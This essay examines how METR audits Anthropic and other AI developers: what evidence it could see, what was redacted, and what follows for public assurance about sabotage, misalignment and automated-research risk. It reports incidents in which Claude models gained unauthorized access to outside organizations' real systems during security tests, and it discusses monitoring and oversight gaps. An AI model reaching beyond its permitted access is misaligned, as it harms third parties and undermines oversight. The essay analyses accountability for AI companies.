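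In two reviews from early 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 without fully endorsing the evidence for them. METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR (2026) also agreed with Anthropic about the risk that the model could automate research, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

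METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's report relied substantially on internal evidence the public couldn't see. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

### A list that turned out to be incomplete

In its 2025 review, METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, because a report that none were found is only as reliable as the search for them.

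Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have gone online, and disclosed three incidents on July 30.

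Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while assembling material for METR. They revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

An auditor sampling at random from the original 141,000 transcripts could not have found the fourth incident if those transcripts didn't include the missed set. The outside request helped before anyone outside had analyzed any transcripts, because Anthropic had to look at its own records again. But Anthropic itself searched all 481 million.

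### Who controls what the evaluator publishes

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. None of the four companies had the right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

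A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the withdrawal. A reader who sees four companies named therefore can't tell whether a fifth started and withdrew. Companies could also redact private information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

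METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected what it published. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that was not particularly relevant. Each choice is defensible on its own, but all of them favor the companies, so the published evidence is probably somewhat more favorable than what METR saw.

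Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting deeper access, similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Five days later, METR published a review under an older and narrower agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of that report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's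 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had the deepest access, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

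Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and state whether a finding depended on that evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

| METR's work | What it could examine | What the companies controlled |
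|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | The full report, some internal documents and data, answers to questions, one interview | Anthropic reviewed the text before publication and changed nothing |
| Report on four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and private information | Each could redact its private information or leave silently, but not veto the report |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review and did neither |
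| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and METR could disclose this |

METR saw the most evidence in November, but its readers got the smallest share of what mattered. They depend on METR for evidence much as a monitor depends on an agent, although METR disclosed the gaps and where they affected its conclusions.

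The difference between the private and public versions of a report can matter even when both are accurate. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A reader as skeptical as Milgrom's buyer would have assumed the least favorable number consistent with the public statement, which is just under 2 and close to the private estimate.

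The distinction mattered because the report also addressed whether the models had crossed a warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### The case for limits, and the replies

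Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything that bears on safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the material in confidence and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. It explained the November redactions by saying that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is partly a safety argument as well, since a description of how one company sped up its research could help others do the same.

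METR has accepted this reasoning at least once. In 2025, it judged that Anthropic's redactions were small, that the company had marked each one, and that publishing the details would have added little to transparency or safety.

These reasons support limiting what the public sees much more than limiting what an auditor sees. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can inspect a secret without telling competitors. Every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to keep the team small and have it work on company equipment, but not to let the company pick which transcripts the team reads.

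Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to secrecy even when the evaluator has seen everything. Cotra works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't tell whether they investigated well, and companies can get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Published evidence also lets competitors copy safety methods that work. It lets outside scientists join the discussion too, and they stand to gain much less from faster AI development than company employees do. Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on an earlier incident described its methods but left out the prompts and code.

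Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can act as a check, arguing that it is too small, too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges also rejects the comparison Anthropic's chief executive had made between embedded evaluators and the supervisors that regulators place in banks, because a bank can't send its supervisor away.

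METR's record answers part of this criticism. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to write that a risk report failed to support its own conclusion. But readers can see only the criticisms METR published, and METR has acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims. Judged by the Gujarat reforms, the arrangement's one clear strength is that METR takes no fee from Anthropic. Anthropic still chose its evaluator, and no second team repeats a random fifth of METR's findings.

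### Grades of assurance and the promises of late 2026

Accountants already sell more than one level of assurance. A full audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are right. A cheaper review gives limited assurance, and the accountant concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. The fixed wording of these conclusions keeps readers from mistaking one for the other.

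The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, proposed a similar scale in its January 2026 paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. The scale's four AI Assurance Levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's October 2026 review, based on a single document from Anthropic, would belong near the bottom of any such scale. The November assessment had far better access but still depended on Anthropic's cooperation, so it would fall well short of the top.

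Grading an auditor's access could spare readers from working it out from footnotes, but a grade would mislead them if it measured only the amount of access. Ten thousand transcripts that a company selected may reveal less than a hundred drawn at random from a complete list, so a useful grade would also show who compiled the list and who chose the sample.

Cotra argues that an auditor needs a claim precise enough to be true or false, and that AI companies' statements about the risk of losing control of their systems are mostly too vague for that. Researchers also haven't settled how to measure the risk. Cotra would therefore have outside investigators produce new evidence before asking them to certify anything.

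In September 2026 several developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic itself works with METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early discussions with several others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. But as Cotra points out, the industry still has to develop shared technical standards for managing the risk of losing control of AI, so these evaluators have no agreed standard to audit against.

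Anthropic also chose these evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment. Paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would remove that conflict of interest, but this would be harder to set up for AI. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, whereas more audit firms volunteered in Gujarat than the scheme had room for. Developers would also have to trust an auditor they hadn't chosen with their most valuable secrets.
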